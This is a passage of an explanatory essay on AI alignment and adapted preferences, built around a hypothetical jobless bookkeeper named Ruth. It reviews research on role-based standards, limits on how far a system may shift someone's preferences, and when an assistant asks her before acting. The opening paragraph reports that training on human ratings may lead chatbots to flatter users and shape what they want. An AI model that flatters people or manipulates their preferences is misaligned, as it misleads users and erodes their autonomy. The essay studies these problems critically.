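Carroll and colleagues argue that some existing methods resemble the riskier objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is close to final reward, because people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them. This may help explain why chatbots flatter their users, but the resemblance doesn't show that any existing assistant has taught its users to want less.

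### Serving a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers should align each AI system with standards suited to its role, rather than with preferences. A general-purpose assistant, they say, should meet the ideal of a good assistant. It admits that it is unsure what a person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision and doesn't pretend to know which option is better. It lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values.

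In practice, raters would judge each answer during training by whether a good assistant would give it, rather than by whether they personally liked it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers partly do this already when they ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. A system would still learn what Ruth wants, but it would use that knowledge as a good assistant would.

Roles help explain why different systems might treat Ruth differently. Her personal assistant could mention the advertisement just once. A job centre's system for helping people find work would have more reason to raise it again, and Ruth would expect it to. But people who agree that a good assistant respects autonomy may still disagree about whether it should mention the job at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate these standards. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based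 Value-alignment*, warns that such participation could worsen existing inequalities, because it depends on social resources that some groups lack. People who have learned to expect little may also demand little of their assistants, in which case adaptation would affect the standards too.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support their position with philosophical argument and a review of earlier research. They haven't tested whether an assistant would treat adapted desires any better if the people rating its answers were trained to use these standards. Carroll is also one of the paper's four authors, and Zhi-Xuan and Gabriel both contributed to *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the agreement between these works is less independent than it looks.

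### Limiting how far a system can change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so designers should control how they do it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They then propose five limits on a system that is trying to improve someone's life:

- It should not increase conflict between the layers.
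- The person should be able to endorse the result when they look back.
- It should not change their preferences too much or too fast.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

The rule about beliefs is the most useful one for Ruth's assistant. If she falsely believes that nobody hires bookkeepers over 50, the assistant may correct her but mustn't encourage the belief to make her feel better. The rule would also forbid the assistant from talking her out of her job search by understating her chances. Kanwal and Tran report that in their earlier research, students' preferences about education changed when they learned that some popular theories of learning were wrong.

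The limit on influence is harder to apply. Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. They cap this gap at any one moment and require its total over time to stay within a budget. Suppose Ruth's desire for an office job is 20 out of 100 and would otherwise stay there. If good news raises it to 30 for a year, the assistant uses 10 points of its budget every month, or 120 in total. If false hope raises it to 50 for one month before it falls back, the assistant uses only 30. Unless the cap rules out the false hope, the budget penalises it less than a lasting recovery. The cap is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her preferences can move from the baseline, however slowly.

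Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention doesn't work when someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, and that intervention may then be needed to protect the person's agency. Adapted preferences are often of this kind, so the framework doesn't settle the cases where Gabriel's objection is strongest. The endorsement requirement also has a weakness, because it uses the preferences the person has at the end, which the system may have helped to form. The other limits make such manipulation harder, but Kanwal and Tran don't say how strict those limits should be. They present a mathematical sketch and report no experiment with the five limits.

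### Saying what "values" means

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how alignment researchers understand values. The team started with four influential papers, searched for work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that were mainly about aligning AI with values. Two team members read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

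They found that 79 per cent of the papers didn't define or describe values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent didn't say whose values they meant. They classed 53 per cent as treating values as static. That figure is the most relevant to coping but one of the least reliable, because the readers agreed on this classification only 51 per cent of the time, little better than chance. The 82 per cent figure is more reliable, because they agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences. The sample favours highly cited papers and papers related to the original four, and it can't show whether researchers have changed their approach since 2024.

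Smart and colleagues want researchers to say what they mean by values and whose values they have in mind, and to draw on anthropology, which studies what people value within a particular society. An assistant built on this advice might ask what having an office job means among Ruth's family and neighbours. If unemployment is shameful there, her cheerfulness about the shop might be a way of saving face. The review is good evidence that the field has relied on preferences without much discussion, but it doesn't test whether an anthropological approach would serve people like Ruth any better.

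### When to leave a desire alone

Even if the assistant is right that Ruth still wants to be a bookkeeper, reviving her hopes could hurt her. Suppose getting the job would benefit her by 40 units, and the renewed disappointment of another rejection would harm her by 6. If her chance is 1 in 20, applying will leave her worse off by 3.7 units on average. She needs a chance of about 13 per cent to break even. Before raising the subject, the assistant should therefore find out whether the job is still open and how well she fits it. It can probably judge these things better than it can judge her feelings.

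In *Happily Hopeless*, colostomy patients whose operations might be reversed didn't grow more content. If people respond to unemployment in a similar way, an assistant that keeps reminding Ruth of what she could have may make it harder for her to enjoy her current life.

Ruth may also know that she is coping. She might say that she would take an office job if offered one tomorrow, but that she has been turned down for eight months and would like some peace. She then has no false belief for the assistant to correct, and she has considered the alternative. If the assistant tried to undo her coping just because it is coping, it would ignore a decision she is entitled to make.

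The assistant could help by expanding Ruth's options instead of trying to change what she wants. It could look for employers who hire people with her experience, or for part-time bookkeeping that would fit around the shop. She would still be free to refuse. Better options also serve most of the targets, including her original desire, her well-being and her informed choice. This approach isn't entirely neutral, since a real opportunity may unsettle her in a way that a hopeless one doesn't.

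Asking her is usually better than acting on a guess. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she still wants office work. Applying in her name has a value of 10 if she does and −20 if she doesn't, because she would have to withdraw and explain herself. Asking first has a value of 9 if she does, allowing for the trouble of answering, and −1 if she doesn't. The expected value is therefore −2 for applying and 5 for asking.

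| What the assistant does | She still wants office work | She doesn't | Average at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies in her name | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Asks her first | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, the assistant should apply without asking only if it is more than 95 per cent sure of what she wants. Methods that infer desires from behaviour are far less reliable than that for people who may be coping. The calculation assumes that she knows what she wants and answers sincerely, but coping can prevent that too. Even so, a mistaken answer is easier to correct than an application she never agreed to.

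The wording of a question can shape the preference a person expresses. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people were more likely to favour a medical treatment when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the odds were the same. Similarly, "Are you sure you want to give up on your career?" and "Are you happy at the shop?" invite different answers. The assistant could instead say that a bookkeeping job has come up, give its honest estimate of her chances, and ask whether she would like to see the details.

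The assistant could also first ask Ruth whether she wants to hear about jobs at all. Her answer would be a preference about how the assistant may influence her. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't directly represent such preferences, but Ruth can state them. She might ask to hear only about part-time work, or to hear nothing about jobs until the spring. The assistant can follow that instruction without deciding which of her desires is the real one.

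If she says no, the assistant should stop, even if it still suspects that she would like to go back. It should ask about options before they disappear for good. If her bookkeeping certificate expires in March and she would have to retake the exams to get it back, a single reminder in February is little trouble for her. She can let it lapse, but she should do so knowingly.
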